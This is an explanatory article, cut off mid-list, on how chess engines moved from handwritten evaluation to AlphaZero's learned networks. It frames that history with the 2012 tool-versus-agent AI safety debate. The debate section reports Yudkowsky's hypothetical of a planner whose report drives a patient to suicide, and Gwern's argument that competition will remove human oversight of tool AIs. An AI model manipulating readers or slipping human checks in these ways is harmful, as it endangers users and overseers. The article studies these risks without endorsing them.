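# AlphaZero and MuZero between tool and agent: learned evaluation and learned models in game-playing search

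## How classical chess engines work, and why they were called tools

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. For about half a century, almost every strong engine searched through possible continuations using the exact rules of the game, and used a formula written by programmers to score the positions where the search stopped. AlphaZero, which the London company DeepMind introduced in 2017, kept the search and the rules but replaced the formula with a neural network that had learned to judge positions from games the program played against itself. MuZero, from 2019, also replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model that predicts what each move leads to. Researchers have since applied descendants of the two programs to video compression, algorithm design and mathematical proof.

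In 2011 and 2012, people who write about the risks of AI began debating whether a very capable AI would have to be an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in the world because of their expected effect on a goal. The alternative was a tool, which produces an answer for someone else to use and pursues no goal itself. Route planners and classical chess engines served as examples of tools. How much of the argument applies to engines that learn depends on exactly why the classical ones counted as tools.

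### Searching a tree of moves

No computer can play out every possible game of chess, so an engine looks a limited distance ahead. The possible moves and positions form a tree. The current position is a node, with a line for each legal move leading to a new node for the resulting position. Each of those nodes has lines for the opponent's replies, and so on. Chess programmers call one layer of the tree, a single move by one side, a ply.

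At the bottom layer of the search, the engine scores each position with an evaluation function. In most classical engines this is a weighted sum, E(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …, where each f measures some feature of the position s and each w sets how much that feature counts. The main feature is material, with a pawn counting 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5, and a queen 9. Suppose White has won a knight for two pawns, which makes +3 − 2 = +1, but White's king has lost two of the pawns that sheltered it, and the programmers subtract 0.2 for each. The total is +0.6, a bit more than half a pawn in White's favor.

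Formulas this crude lasted for decades because coding expert knowledge is slow and every extra feature takes time that the search could use. Programmers who tried to model how people think about the board mostly got weak programs.

To get from scores at the bottom to a move at the top, the engine assumes that each side will pick what is best for itself. White wants a high number and Black a low one. So the engine gives a node where White is to move the highest value among the nodes below it, and a node where Black is to move the lowest. This rule is called minimax. Here is a search of two plies, in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each:

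| White's move | Scores after Black's replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6, +0.2, +0.9 | +0.2 |
| B | −0.5, +1.0, +0.3 | −0.5 |
| C | +0.7, +0.4, +1.1 | +0.4 |

Move B contains a tempting +1.0, but Black would never allow it. White should play C.

The engine can reach the same answer without evaluating all nine positions. Suppose it reads the table from left to right and top to bottom. After it has searched move A, White is sure of at least +0.2. The first reply to B scores −0.5, so Black can hold White to −0.5 or worse there, whatever the other two replies score. B therefore cannot beat A, and the engine skips, or prunes, the rest of that row. Move C still needs all three replies, which makes seven evaluations in total. The general method is called alpha-beta pruning, after two bounds that the program carries down the tree. Alpha is the score White has already secured elsewhere,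 and beta is the score to which Black can already hold White. Once alpha is at least as large as beta, the engine can stop searching that node and still make the same final choice as full minimax.

How much this saves depends on luck or on good guesses about which moves to try first. If the engine had started with B, it would have needed all nine evaluations. If it had started with C and tried Black's strongest reply first against A and B, it would have needed only five. In the best case, searching a tree with b moves at each node and an even depth of d plies takes 2b^(d/2) − 1 evaluations instead of b^d. A typical chess position has roughly 35 legal moves, so searching eight plies takes about 2.25 trillion evaluations without pruning and about 3 million with perfect ordering. No engine orders its moves perfectly, but the size of this gap is why programmers put so much work into move ordering.

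The search tree contains no guesses, because the rules of chess determine which position follows each move. The part of a search that works out the next position is called the dynamics model, and in a classical engine it is the rules written as code. All the guesswork is in the evaluation, which is therefore much less reliable than the tree.

### Deep Blue

The deep searchers kept winning the debate over whether to improve the guesses or search deeper. According to the encyclopedia article *Computer Chess and Search*, the convincing playoff win of a machine called Belle was perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. Cray Blitz, which won the world computer championship in 1983, began as a selective program that discarded unpromising moves at every node. Its programmers found that the time saved often did not justify the risk of discarding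 a good move, and a faster computer let them stop doing this. In the *Scientific American* article *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) reported that machines had beaten grandmasters and asked whether the world champion would be next.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attributed the result to a chip that could run a chess search by itself, large-scale parallel computing, search extensions (extra plies along lines that seem to need them, such as a series of checks), a complex evaluation function, and a database of grandmaster games. The machine had 30 computers with 16 chess chips each and examined an average of 200 million positions a second. At that rate, the eight-ply search above would take about three hours without pruning, and about 15 milliseconds with pruning and perfect move ordering.

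Each Deep Blue chip had circuits for generating legal moves and detecting repeated positions, an evaluation function with a fast part and a slow part, and control logic for alpha-beta search. The designers set out to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, then add terms for every known weakness of computer players. They left connections for extra reprogrammable hardware in case new weaknesses turned up. Deep Blue therefore scored positions by criteria that people had chosen and built into the hardware.

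### Some terms from reinforcement learning

AlphaZero and its relatives come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which programs improve by trial and error, and they are described in that field's terms. A reward is a number the program receives after a move. In chess it is usually +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no reward before the game ends. The value of a position is the total reward a player can expect from there on. It serves the same purpose as an evaluation function, but on a scale of results instead of pawns. A policy gives each possible move a probability. Self-play means training on games the program plays against itself, so the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. Researchers in this field call anything that picks actions an "agent", a much looser meaning than the word has in the safety debate.

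Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is the main alternative to alpha-beta. It grows the tree one path at a time. Each pass, called a simulation or visit, starts from the current position and follows moves that look promising until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds this position, estimates its value and uses the estimate to update a running average for every move on the path. Early versions made the estimate by playing random moves to the end of the game, hence the name. After many simulations, the program usually plays the move it has visited most. MCTS runs fewer simulations through branches that look poor, whereas alpha-beta drops a branch only when it provably cannot affect the choice of move.

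### The argument that software is a tool

Holden Karnofsky gave the contrast between tools and agents its usual form in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. As he understood the institute's position, an AI far beyond human intelligence would have a utility function, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is, and would reshape the world to maximize it, so a good outcome depended on writing the right function. Karnofsky objected that the institute had ignored a safer kind of system.

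His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Tricking the user would serve no purpose. He added that every application he knew of worked in essentially the same way, but he mentioned the chess engine Rybka only once, in a list with Google Search, Siri and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson. Chess engines needed little explanation, because anyone who has gone over a game with one has seen a column of candidate moves, each with a score and an expected continuation, and has felt free to disregard them.

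In Karnofsky's more exact version of the distinction, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. A tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, including the alternatives and the likely consequences, while an agent executes the action. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, which he thought was possible in nearly all modern software.

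This is a slightly different claim from the one about Google Maps, which Karnofsky described as having no single parameter to maximize. A chess engine does have one, since minimax works by maximizing and minimizing a score. The more exact claim is about where the maximizing happens. An engine maximizes over positions in a tree, and the step that shows the result to a user maximizes nothing. A classical engine separates these steps cleanly, with one piece of code returning a move and a score and another printing them.

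It is also very easy to undo. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had discussed the same question by phone and email a year before the essay. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who took the institute's worries seriously, pointed out that someone could attach a trivial "master" program to a question-answering system. The master would repeatedly ask for the best next action and carry it out, and the two together would make a powerful optimizer. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you connect the car to it, which is neither easy nor tempting. Connecting a chess engine to a game is both easy and tempting, and programmers have entered engines in tournaments against one another since the 1970s. When Deep Blue played Kasparov, a member of the IBM team moved the pieces, but he was not there to second-guess the machine. Karnofsky counted Watson's television appearance on *Jeopardy!*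 as "agent mode", and by that standard Deep Blue was in agent mode for the whole match.

Karnofsky expected two further objections. The first was that a tool might have to gather data, and so start acting. He replied that it would take its data as given and could recommend collecting more. The second was that a tool might improve itself into an agent. He saw no reason why an improvement process could not stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool.

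Karnofsky also wrote in the emails that in an environment whose rules people fully understand, a program could in theory learn by trial and error and become superhuman without its makers knowing how to win, "though you do have to know the rules". This is a fair description of AlphaZero, which appeared six years later. Karnofsky thought the possibility was beside the point, because actual chess engines had come from people working out the right algorithm and running it on fast hardware.

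### Two replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered later in 2012. He thought the instruction to "just report" an answer hid most of the difficulty, and he used Deep Blue as an example. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and you ask why, the answer is a tree of billions of move sequences with a number at the end of each. (He described the evaluation as trained on millions of games, which fits later engines better than Deep Blue.) People had designed every part of the system but still could not follow its reasoning in any particular case. This matters little in chess, where a bad recommendation loses a game. It matters more if a planner recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will supposedly cure cancer, and nobody can verify that.

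If the designers respond by making the quality of the report part of what the program optimizes, the program's calculation will include the report's effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program replies that he will certainly die soon, he kills himself in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. One can object that nobody would build the program this way, and that a sensible design would keep finding the answer separate from presenting it. Another reader, commenting under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the essay, identified the weakness more precisely. He asked whether such a program predicts the result of people carrying out an action or the result of the program printing it. These are hard to separate for a system that models the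 whole world. A chess engine never faces the problem, because the rules of chess determine what follows a move and don't include screens or readers.

Yudkowsky's other main point was about how far anyone can reason from such programs to stronger ones. His example was the Rubik's Cube, which has exact rules, as chess does. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 turns, and another 15 to find a computer method that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People did this through mathematics and new algorithms, so a planner that was to outdo them on such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. Chess engines only run the algorithm they were given, faster than a person could. Rybka's harmlessness is therefore poor evidence about the planner. This weakens Karnofsky's argument, since he did rely on the record of existing software, but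 it doesn't contradict his account of engines themselves.

Yudkowsky also objected that most software already acts without asking anyone. For example, computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, turned this observation into an argument about incentives. If a human check takes up half the time of a trading decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the whole process. As the software improves, its owner therefore gains more by removing the person.

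In "advanced chess", a human and an engine play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, they left most of the play to several engines and chose among the moves these suggested. According to Gwern, by around 2007 games increasingly turned on human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, and the human role has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. Chess is a favorable example for the argument that human involvement becomes a burden, because games have a clear result and a wrong move hurts nobody, so teams could test this at little risk. Where mistakes are serious or slow to appear, people have more reason to keep a human check, and Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change.

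Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, or which part of a problem to spend computation on, will get better answers than one that cannot. Yudkowsky had made a related claim years earlier, that even a question-answering AI needs goals to decide how to think, which Karnofsky had found vague. Chess engines may illustrate why the two sides misunderstood each other. Alpha-beta already uses what it has found to select where to look next, and MCTS does so at every step. If that counts as agency, classical engines always had some, and it gave them no goals outside the game.

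### Six reasons

These texts yield six reasons for calling a classical chess engine a tool. Their authors spell out some of them and merely assume others.

1. Exact rules written by people. The engine cannot be mistaken about what position follows a move. Karnofsky mentions that the rules of chess are fully known, but in a remark about learning, so its place on this list is a reconstruction.
2. An evaluation written by people. Karnofsky states this as history, when he says that people worked out the algorithms themselves. He does not present it as part of what makes something a tool.
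3. An objective set by the programmers. This is implicit in the parameter P, which the program is given and has no means of revising. For an engine it is checkmate.
4. A search confined to the problem. Every node in the tree is a chess position. None stands for the user, the opponent's nerves or the computer's power supply. None of the writers offers this as a reason; it emerges from asking why Yudkowsky's patient has no counterpart in chess.
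5. Output that others act on. This is Karnofsky's own criterion, stated outright, and the one that Gwern expects competition to wear away.
6. A program that does not change in use. Karnofsky comes close to stating it with his fixed data set and his self-improvement process that stops.

An engine can lose any one of these six properties and keep the rest. Some engines of the 1990s adjusted their opening books after each game, so they changed with use. Stockfish, long the strongest classical engine, now scores positions with a neural network but still searches using the exact rules of chess.

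The reasons also don't carry equal weight. If a short script connected Rybka to an internet chess server and played whatever move it recommended, Rybka would become an agent by Karnofsky's formula, since it would calculate an action and execute it. Hardly anyone would think it more dangerous than before. It would still search only chess positions, which suggests that this limit on its search, a reason nobody in the debate wrote down, mattered more to its being called a tool than the human at the board did.

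## AlphaZero: a learned evaluation inside a search with exact rules

The evaluation written by people was the first of the six properties to be replaced, and this happened gradually. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that scored positions with a weighted sum of features, as chess engines do, but learned most of the weights by playing against a copy of itself. It compared its score for a position with the score from searching a few plies ahead, which is usually more accurate because the search takes the opponent's replies into account. The program then adjusted its weights to bring the two scores closer together. Samuel still wrote the features, and he fixed the weight for being ahead in pieces so that the learning could not drift away from winning.

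Researchers now call this temporal-difference learning, because the program learns from the difference between an earlier estimate and a later one. In its simplest form the update is

v(sₜ) ← v(sₜ) + α[v(sₜ₊₁) − v(sₜ)]

where v(sₜ) is the estimated value of the position at time t, and α is a small number that sets how far to move the estimate. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the later estimate. Over many games, the results work their way back to the positions that led to them.

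In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM built TD-Gammon, which applied the same idea to a neural network, a function with thousands of adjustable numbers (its parameters) instead of a short list of weights. After more than a million games of backgammon against itself, it played about as well as the best human players. Experts changed how they played some openings after studying its choices.

Learned evaluation was decades old when DeepMind took it up. But Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues point out in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that the earlier self-play programs had a lot of help from people, who designed their input features, picked starting values for the pieces, or supplied an existing program as a training opponent.

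Chess was also harder than backgammon. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the main attempts to learn a chess evaluation. NeuroChess, from 1995, fed 175 handwritten features into a neural network and won 13% of its games against the free program GnuChess. Twenty years later, Giraffe reached roughly the level of an international master, far below the best engines. All these programs used their learned evaluation inside an alpha-beta search, where a fast handwritten formula always beat a slow network.

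### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Go needed learned evaluation more than chess did, because nobody had managed to write a good formula for evaluating Go positions. A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. The best programs before 2016 used MCTS and evaluated new positions with rollouts, which are quick playouts to the end of the game. They reached the level of a strong amateur.

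AlphaGo added two neural networks to this search, a policy network to suggest moves and a value network to judge positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how they were trained in three stages. The researchers first trained the policy network on 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict the human move 57% of the time. They then trained a copy of it to win games against its own earlier versions, and the copy came to beat the original in more than 80% of games. Finally, they trained the value network to predict the winner of games that this copy played against itself.

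When the team trained the value network on complete human games, the network memorized the results. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same outcome, so a network can score well by recognizing the game. The team fixed this by generating 30 million new positions, each from a separate game.

AlphaGo evaluated positions by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout. This version won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only the network or only rollouts. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1, losing the fourth game after evaluating a position incorrectly.

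In 2017, AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and the rollouts, and merged the two networks into one with two outputs. It started from random play and played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

To test the value of human games, Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design on them. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, but it played worse, and the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours of training.

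AlphaZero removed most of what was still specific to Go in AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero exploited the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected, which is not true of chess, where pawns move in one direction. It was also designed for games that always have a winner. AlphaZero relies on neither property, and its designers used almost the same settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Learning to Play*, a 2026 book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player can be "general *and* strong". The training method is general, but the trained programs are as specialized as Deep Blue was, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and the chess network cannot play Go.

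### How the search works

AlphaZero's network takes a position s and returns two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. The first output, p, gives each move a probability, which the search uses to select moves to explore, much as a classical engine uses move ordering. The second output, v, replaces the evaluation function with a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player to move. In chess, the input is 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares, which record the current position and the previous seven, along with castling rights, repetitions and similar facts. No grid encodes a judgment about chess, such as how much an exposed king matters.

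For every move a from a position s in its tree, the program stores three numbers. N(s, a) is how many simulations have gone through the move, Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions they reached, and P(s, a) is the move's prior, meaning the probability that the network gave it. At each node on the way down the tree, the program picks the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

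This rule is called PUCT. The sum under the square root counts the visits to all moves from s, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The part after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely visited. A move's bonus shrinks when the search visits that move and grows slowly when it visits others.

As a made-up example, suppose White has three moves, c is 1.5, and the search has made 100 visits so far, so the square root of the visit count is 10.

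| Move | Prior P | Average value Q | Visits N | Bonus | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.20 | 70 | 9.0 / 71 = 0.127 | 0.327 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.15 | 25 | 4.5 / 26 = 0.173 | 0.323 |
| C | 0.10 | +0.10 | 5 | 1.5 / 6 = 0.250 | 0.350 |

The next simulation goes to C, even though C has the lowest prior and the lowest average, because five visits are too few to rule it out.

The program now follows the same rule through the positions below C until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree. In the next step, called expansion, it adds a node for this position and runs the network on it once. The network's probabilities become the priors for the moves from there, and its v, say −0.40 from White's point of view, becomes the value of the position.

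In the last step, backup, the program goes back up the path, adds one visit to each move on it, and updates each move's average with the new value. (It flips the value's sign wherever Black is to move, since a gain for White is a loss for Black.) C's average falls from +0.10 to (5 × 0.10 − 0.40) / 6, or about +0.02, and its total drops to about 0.23, so the next simulation goes to A.

When the time is up, the program plays the move with the most visits. If the search in the example stopped here, the counts would be 70, 25 and 6, and the program would play A. Visit counts are a safer guide than averages because one evaluation that is too high can raise the average of a move the search has barely examined. A move collects many visits only if its average stays high as the search continues.

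A classical engine instead uses minimax, which passes a single score from the bottom of the tree to the top, so one badly wrong evaluation can decide the move. Silver and colleagues suggested that this is why neural networks had done poorly in alpha-beta search. The networks make occasional large errors, which minimax tends to select and averaging tends to cancel. This explanation was reasonable in 2017, but Stockfish's later history is evidence against it.

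### How the network learns

During training, AlphaZero plays both sides of every game, with 800 simulations per move. It chooses moves at random in proportion to their visits, and mixes some noise into the priors at the top of the tree so that even unpromising moves get an occasional try. For each position it saves the fractions of visits that the moves received, π, and the final result of the game for the player to move, z, which is +1, 0 or −1. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

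l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes the network for predicting the wrong result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's visit fractions. The third discourages large parameters, which helps to prevent memorizing. (Its c is a different constant from the one in PUCT.)

In the example, the visit fractions for A, B and C are 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, while the network's probabilities were 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If the network had estimated White's expected result as +0.15 and White won, the first term would be (1 − 0.15)² ≈ 0.72 and the second about 0.79. Training would raise the value estimate for this position, raise the probability of A, and lower those of B and C.

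This works because the search plays better than the network that guides it. Silver and colleagues measured the difference for AlphaGo Zero in Elo points, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. The full program was rated 5,185, while the network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. Each round of training moves the network's initial estimates closer to the search's results, and the next search starts from these better estimates, so the program improves without human examples of good play.

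In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours and overtook Stockfish after four. Throughout training, 5,000 of Google's specialized chips, called TPUs, generated games, so the four hours that newspapers emphasized amounted to about 20,000 chip-hours.

### Where the written rules remain

In three places, the code around AlphaZero's neural network uses game rules that programmers wrote. The network itself has to learn what it needs from the games. Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero* describes the network as having been given only the rules of each game, but it would be more accurate to say that the search was given them.

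- Transitions. When a simulation plays a move, the written rules produce the next position. This is the dynamics model, and it is as exact as Deep Blue's.
- Legal moves. The network's output has a slot for each of 4,672 conceivable chess moves. The program sets the illegal ones to zero and rescales the rest, so even an untrained network never plays an illegal move.
- Game endings. The rules determine when a game is over and who won. If a simulation reaches checkmate, the program uses the true result instead of the network's estimate.

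The rules about endings also determine z, the result that the network learns to predict. Every learned number in AlphaZero therefore depends on a human-written definition of winning. The network can badly misjudge which player is ahead, but it has no influence over what counts as a win.

Because the transitions are exact, a user can also check AlphaZero's work to some extent. Every move in a line it predicts is legal and leads to exactly the position used in the search, so a grandmaster can play the line out on a board and look for a better reply. MuZero lacks this guarantee because it learns the transitions too.

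### The matches against Stockfish

DeepMind tested AlphaZero against Stockfish, a free engine that had won the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in 2016. Stockfish's evaluation was still a weighted sum of handwritten features, and its developers had tuned the weights partly by hand and partly automatically. In the first match, which Silver and colleagues reported in the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

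Chess programmers complained about the match conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, pointed out that a fixed minute per move kept Stockfish from spending extra time at critical moments, a feature its developers had put a lot of effort into. He also said that the version was a year old, that it ran with more search threads than anyone had properly tested, and that its hash table, which stores the results of positions already searched, was far too small. The table's one gigabyte held roughly 100 million entries, while Stockfish searched about 4 billion positions per move at 70 million a second. Others objected that Stockfish had no opening book and that AlphaZero ran on much more powerful hardware.

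A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a longer match under conditions close to those of the championship.

| | First match (2017) | Main match (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB hash table | 44 processor cores, 32 GB hash table |
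| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |

With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and a little over 57% in the second, equivalent to Elo leads of about 100 and 50 points respectively. The first match had overstated AlphaZero's advantage, as critics said, but AlphaZero still won under the better conditions of the second. It also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong opening book, and it outscored Stockfish even with only a tenth of the thinking time.

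The complaint about hardware is hard to settle. Stockfish could not use TPUs, and AlphaZero would have been far too slow without them or similar chips. Silver and colleagues' decision to run each program on the hardware it was designed for is defensible, but it leaves open how much of AlphaZero's lead came from the chips. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody else could repeat the match.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish even though Stockfish examined about a thousand times as many positions per second. AlphaZero's network needed far more computation per position than the evaluation functions of deep-searching engines, but its evaluations were good enough to make up for the smaller search.

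### Stockfish adopts a neural network

The open-source project Leela Chess Zero rebuilt AlphaZero's method from the published papers and soon played about as well as Stockfish. Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival engine Komodo, correctly guessed that the strongest engine would be a hybrid, with a neural network inside an ordinary alpha-beta search.

The network that made this possible came from shogi. In 2018 the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu designed a kind of evaluation network small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor, and called it NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network" with the initials reversed. In the version Stockfish first used, each input stands for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on e5". There are about 41,000 inputs, but at most 30 are on at a time for each king, because the board has at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

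NNUE's first layer, by far its largest, adds up a list of numbers for each input that is on. Most moves switch only two or three inputs on or off, so the program keeps the old total, subtracts the lists that no longer apply and adds the new ones. (If a king moves, it has to recompute that king's half.) The remaining layers are tiny, so these updates avoid most of the computation that AlphaZero's network repeats at every position. This suits a search that visits millions of closely related positions every second.

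Stockfish 12 introduced NNUE, a neural network evaluation, in September 2020. Its developers reported that it would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games against Stockfish 11 as it lost, where a pair means the same opening played once with each color. The network was slower than the old formula, but its better evaluations more than made up for the lost speed. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search, which doesn't average evaluations, so this result also weakens the theory that neural networks need averaging.

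Stockfish phased out its handwritten evaluation gradually. The early networks learned to predict the scores that Stockfish's search produced with the handwritten formula, so they still relied indirectly on human chess knowledge. Later networks learned largely from positions evaluated by Leela, which had learned from self-play. For a while Stockfish kept the old formula for lopsided positions, where a rough evaluation is good enough. Its developers deleted the formula in 2023, and Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024, was the first release without it.

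Stockfish has since become clearly stronger than Leela. As of 2026, neural networks evaluate positions in the strongest engines, and the rules of chess are still written as ordinary code.

### A tool with a learned evaluation

For a few years after 2020, Stockfish had a setting that switched its neural network on or off. With the network on, the program still took a position and returned a move, a score and an expected continuation, and players used it as before. Turning the network on does not seem to have made Stockfish any less of a tool. An evaluation written by people, the second reason on the list, was therefore never a requirement, and Karnofsky had not claimed that it was.

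The change made the evaluation harder to inspect, though. With a weighted sum, a programmer can see how much each feature contributed to a score and change any weight that looks wrong, but a network's output has no such breakdown. Yudkowsky had complained that nobody could follow Deep Blue's enormous tree. AlphaZero's tree is much smaller, but the scores in it are now opaque as well.

AlphaZero's search favors positions with a high v, which is only a learned estimate of the chance of winning, so the search may depart from the objective its makers gave it. Classical engines had the same problem. Having the most material doesn't win a chess game, and an engine that counts material will sometimes take a pawn and get mated. AlphaZero's estimate is if anything closer to the real objective, because training fits it directly to the results of games. But the program played those games against itself.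 There is no particular reason to trust the estimate in positions unlike any from those games, which researchers call out of distribution, and a mistake in it can't be traced to a line of code.

The sixth reason, that the program does not change in use, holds for AlphaZero during a match, when its parameters stay fixed, as Stockfish's do. During training, however, AlphaZero changes constantly, and its own moves determine which positions it learns from next. Gwern thought that a system able to choose its own data would outperform one that could not, and counted this as a step from tool to agent. AlphaZero's training fits the first half of that claim well. It fits the second half less clearly, because during those nine hours the program could choose only among chess positions, and it learned from them only how to pick moves and predict results.

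## Whether the evaluation network looks ahead by itself

A classical engine looks ahead only through its hand-written search, which a programmer can read and a user can limit to a fixed number of plies or positions. AlphaZero also has a hand-written search, but its network learns to predict what that search will find. The network could make these predictions by working out some of the consequences of moves itself. If it learns to do this, part of the planning takes place among millions of learned parameters, where it is hard to read and isn't restricted by limits on the search.

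The rival explanation is that the network has stored an enormous number of patterns, such as the typical geometry of a knight fork, and calculates nothing about future moves. Both kinds of network could play well, so good play alone can't distinguish them.

### Playing without a search

The simplest test is to switch the search off and see how well the program still plays. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, did this for AlphaZero and Leela, and also trained a network to play without search. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program runs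 the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction, without generating any future positions.

The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Its rating against other programs there was only 2299. The ratings below come from a separate tournament among the programs.

| Program | How it chooses a move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
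|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy network alone | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value network alone | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Search with 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Policy network alone | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Value network alone | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Search with 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | Network alone | 2,299 | 95.4% |
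| Stockfish 16 | Search, 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

(A value network can only choose a move by scoring the position after each legal move, so those two rows include one ply of written look-ahead.)

Removing the search from AlphaZero and Leela lowers their ratings by between 440 and 693 points. Limiting the search therefore weakens these programs, but they still play well. Leela's value network alone is rated within about 50 points of AlphaZero searching with 400 simulations.

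The transformer can't have memorized its answers position by position, because only 14.7% of the ordinary test positions, mostly from openings, and 1.33% of the puzzle positions also appeared in its training data. But it could still rely on stored patterns, since patterns such as forks recur in new positions. Some of these networks' strengths even seem to suit patterns better than calculation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can never break. A search that stops after a fixed number of moves will keep finding the stronger side ahead in material. The paper's network, with no search, correctly judges the position a draw and finds the only move that holds it.

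### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

To find out what a network computes, researchers examine its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers record the activations g for many positions, label each position with a fact about it, and fit a list of weights w so that the weighted sum w · g predicts the label. If the probe also works on new positions, the network represents that fact in a simple form. The probe might instead have learned to work out the fact itself, so careful researchers compare it with a probe on the raw board or on an untrained network.

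McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed AlphaZero's network for a broad range of human chess concepts and recorded when each one appeared during training, and in which layers. The network came to represent many of the concepts that programmers used to write into evaluation functions. This is weak evidence about look-ahead, though, because concepts like king safety describe the current position, and a network could represent them without calculating any moves. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the network uses the information.

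In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't already have. They compared AlphaZero's games with human games and found features that appeared only in AlphaZero's. They then extracted concepts from the network's activations and kept those that were new by this comparison and that they could teach to another program. Four top grandmasters studied example positions to test whether people could understand and apply the concepts. Such a concept might be a plan or just an unfamiliar pattern, so these experiments don't show how much planning would remain if the search were limited.

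### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested directly for look-ahead in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied Leela's policy network without its search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about one square at one layer.

The team started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the follow-up, the player's next move after the opponent's reply. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move, even though nothing has happened on h4 yet.

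To check this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, which tests whether a network uses a piece of information:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the correct move.
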